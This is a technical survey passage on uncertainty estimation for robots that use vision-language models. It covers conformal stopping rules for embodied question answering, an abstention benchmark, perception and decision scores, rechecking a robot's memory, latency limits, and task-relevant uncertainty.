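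Robots that map buildings have long chosen their movements to gather information. *Concept-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes two aims in that work: reducing uncertainty in the map and collecting data relevant to a task. A view can reduce uncertainty in the map without helping with the task.

The calculation also fails if the two views share an error, as successive frames often do. If dark coffee in a dark cup is hard to detect from any angle, the chance of a spill after a second "empty" result is much higher than 1.3%.

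### Exploring until the answer is clear

In embodied question answering, a robot explores a building to answer a question such as "did I leave the stove on?" and must decide when to stop. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method that uses a vision-language model both to choose promising directions and to answer the question.

At each stop, the model gives every possible answer y a probability f(y). It also gives a relevance score, Rel, which is its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether it is confident about answering from the current view. The software combines them:

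score(y) = Rel × (f(y) − 1)

If the robot faces an empty wall, Rel is close to 0, so every answer scores close to 0, the highest possible value, and none is eliminated. If the robot sees the stove clearly, Rel might be 0.9 and the probabilities 0.85 for "off" and 0.15 for "on". The scores are then −0.14 and −0.77, and a threshold of −0.5 eliminates "on". The robot stops when only one answer remains.

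Ren, Clark and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the threshold. For each of 300 recorded episodes, they found the lowest score the right answer received at any step. They then picked a threshold that, with a chosen probability, the right answer should stay above throughout a new episode. As with KnowNo, the guarantee does not give the probability that the robot is right when it commits to an answer early.

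In 200 simulated episodes with multiple-choice questions, the method used about 71% of the permitted steps to reach a 58% success rate, while a rule based on relevance alone used 85%. Stopping when the entropy of the answers was low did much worse, because the model often gave confident answers even when the view was irrelevant.

More exploration could not correct the model's misreadings. Success levelled off at around 60% even when the robot used all its steps, largely because the model answered wrongly even after relevant objects had come into view. Fine-tuning the model on similar questions raised success from 56.2% to 68.1%. In six trials with a physical robot, the calibrated rule and the relevance rule each succeeded four times, and both failures came after the robot had a relevant view.

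Later methods use other stopping rules. *CommCP* (2026), which coordinates several robots, multiplies each answer's probability by the relevance score and accepts an answer when exactly one product passes a threshold the user chooses. *EfficientEQA* (2024) stops when a frame is an outlier compared with the rest of the episode, on the assumption that this frame contains the answer. That assumption could fail if the frame stands out because of an unusual object unrelated to the question.

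Overconfidence can also lead the robot in the wrong direction. *Prune-Then-Plan* (2025) calibrates the model's confidence at each step against human judgements and uses that confidence only to reject implausible directions. A conventional planner then chooses among the rest by measures such as distance, so the model's preference for a wrong direction matters only if it causes the right one to be rejected.

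### When another look cannot help

A robot can waste time exploring when the question it was asked is missing information. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, asked 50 people to write questions for a robot about videos of indoor spaces. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% left out something the robot would need. In one of the paper's examples, a person asks about a pillow without saying which one, and the robot wanders around the house.

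The researchers then built a test with 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of six models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often it declined and gives a response that might help in each case.

| Problem | Example | Gemini declined | People declined | Response that might help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects match | What is on the white cabinet? | 4.4% | 88.6% | Ask which one |
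| Information missing | Who put the vase on the table? | 86.3% | 99.1% | Report that the video does not show it |
| Needs physical contact | What is inside the box? | 60.9% | 98.7% | Open the box |
| False assumption | What is the teddy bear on the bed made of? (there is none) | 39.7% | 94.2% | Correct the assumption |
| Matter of taste | Is the painting beautiful? | 15.1% | 75.2% | Ask what the person likes |

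Overall, Gemini declined 42.8% of the questions and people declined 91.2%. These figures don't measure unnecessary refusals, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. They also group all refusals together, although only some of these problems call for asking a question, and another view might not resolve any of them.

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of uncertainty that need different remedies. Its perception score is meant to be a lower limit on the probability that a model has identified the objects in an image correctly. Its decision score estimates the probability that the model's driving plan obeys ten rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. The paper calls these "uncertainty scores", but higher values mean more certainty.

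When the perception score is below 0.7, the robot turns its camera, switches to another camera or waits briefly, then takes a new image. The table shows results on 50 real driving scenes with LLaVA-1.5, an older open model.

| Version | Perception score | Decision score | Estimated chance that the plan obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one look | 0.842 | 0.279 | n/a |
| Original model, looking again | 0.936 | 0.306 | 31.6% |
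| Fine-tuned on plans that passed the rules | 0.936 | 0.931 | 93.3% |
| The same, leaving out unclear images | 0.936 | 0.955 | 95.9% |

Looking again improved the perception score but barely changed the decision score. The model mainly needed training on how to plan, which a single combined score would not have shown. Four of the 50 plans broke a rule, and all four had decision scores below the threshold of 0.7. The paper does not report how many good plans that threshold would also have rejected.

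Taking new images until one passes can make the perception score less reliable. Suppose the model misidentifies a scene, and each new image has an independent 20% chance of passing anyway. With up to five images, the chance that one passes is 67%. The calibration images did not go through this selection, so the score no longer has the same meaning. Even without retakes, the score is not a guaranteed lower limit for a single image, because conformal prediction guarantees an error rate chosen in advance, while Bhatt and colleagues calculate the error rate from each image's own confidence values.

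### Rechecking a robot's memory

A robot can also look again at images it has already recorded. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) presents UQ-DAAAM, a system that stores a written description of each object along a robot's route. It obtains descriptions from about three frames per object and checks whether they agree. If they disagree too much, it selects up to two more recorded frames, so the robot does not need to move.

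The software converts each description into a list of numbers and measures the volume these lists span. For two fluent descriptions with similarity c, the squared volume is 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c is 0.9 and 0.91 when c is 0.3. The uncertainty score is the logarithm of the squared volume, with extra weight for descriptions whose words had low probabilities.

Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone define the value of a new frame as the expected drop in this score. Computing it would require describing every candidate frame, so their system chooses frames in which the object is large and central. They prove that this is the best choice if such frames tend to lower the score more than others do.

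A lower score does not always mean a more accurate description. Under the paper's formula, adding a description whose words all have probabilities near 1 almost never raises the raw score, even if it contradicts the earlier descriptions. The score falls most when the new description repeats the earlier ones. In one example, a clearer frame showed a bicycle rack, but the system still described it as a phone booth, and the normalised score fell from 0.891 to 0.822.

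Answers to questions about the route are a better test. Several versions of the system ran on outdoor recordings, each with the same limit on extra frames.

| How the system chose objects to recheck | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No rechecking | 71.1% |
| Agreement across rephrased questions | 71.3% |
| Word probabilities | 71.4% |
| At random | 71.6% |
| Entropy over meanings | 73.3% |
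| Poorest views, without an uncertainty score | 73.8% |
| Spread of the model's internal features | 74.3% |
| UQ-DAAAM's score | 76.1% |

The choice of estimator mattered more here than the threshold. Two of the uncertainty scores did no better than random choice, whereas rechecking anywhere from the most uncertain 10% of objects to the most uncertain 40% changed accuracy only from 74.8% to 77.0%. This is the opposite of the pattern in the Gaus study, probably because these scores use different evidence and determine where to use limited resources. Although the descriptions improved, the average error in locating objects rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres on the longest recordings.

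### Computing time

An uncertainty estimate can't improve a decision if it arrives after the robot has to act. A controller that runs 20 times a second has 50 milliseconds per step. If one run of a classifier takes 10 milliseconds, 30 dropout runs in sequence take 300 milliseconds, or six steps. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time. On Ego4D, the extra runs changed only about 2% of the decisions, so the plain softmax score would be the better choice there.

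Ensembles can be fast enough for a physical robot, as the two-copy method of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues was for theirs, although it requires storing and training a second copy. Sinha and colleagues call ensembles computationally infeasible for the largest robot models, which is too strong as a general rule. They recommend lightweight methods, such as conformal prediction, that work on top of an existing model.

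A robot can also reserve slower, more precise estimates for cases where they might change its decision. If the threshold is a 5% chance of error, a more precise estimate is unlikely to matter when a reliable fast score puts the chance at 0.1% or 60%, but it might at 4%. This approach doesn't help when the fast score is confidently wrong.

UQ-DAAAM requests extra descriptions while the system shuts down after a run, so they improve the robot's memory for later questions but can't help it while it is moving. The system's average speed of 13.5 frames a second, faster than its camera's 10, therefore doesn't show that the robot can get these descriptions in time to act on them.

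### Uncertainty that is relevant and actionable

Sinha and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates for general-purpose robots need to be task-relevant and actionable as well as calibrated. A task-relevant estimate concerns something that affects the task, such as whether a cup is full, rather than the colour of the tablecloth. An actionable estimate helps the robot choose a response, such as withdrawing, asking or exploring, or helps engineers decide what data to collect.

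Engineers can measure the decision value of an uncertainty estimate by comparing the total loss from a robot's choices with and without it, counting movement, waiting and demands on human attention as losses. They need to make this comparison with the robot's real fallback and the people who will answer its questions, because an estimate that is useful when a helper replies promptly may be worthless when nobody replies for a minute.

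A robot with a well-calibrated estimate can still miss a danger if the estimate is for the wrong event. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot asked to clean a kitchen, with the unspoken expectation that it will not mix bleach and ammonia. The robot could identify both bottles correctly and be almost certain to pour them without a spill. If its definition of success covers only a clean floor, its estimated chance of error will be low, and the threshold rule will let it go ahead.
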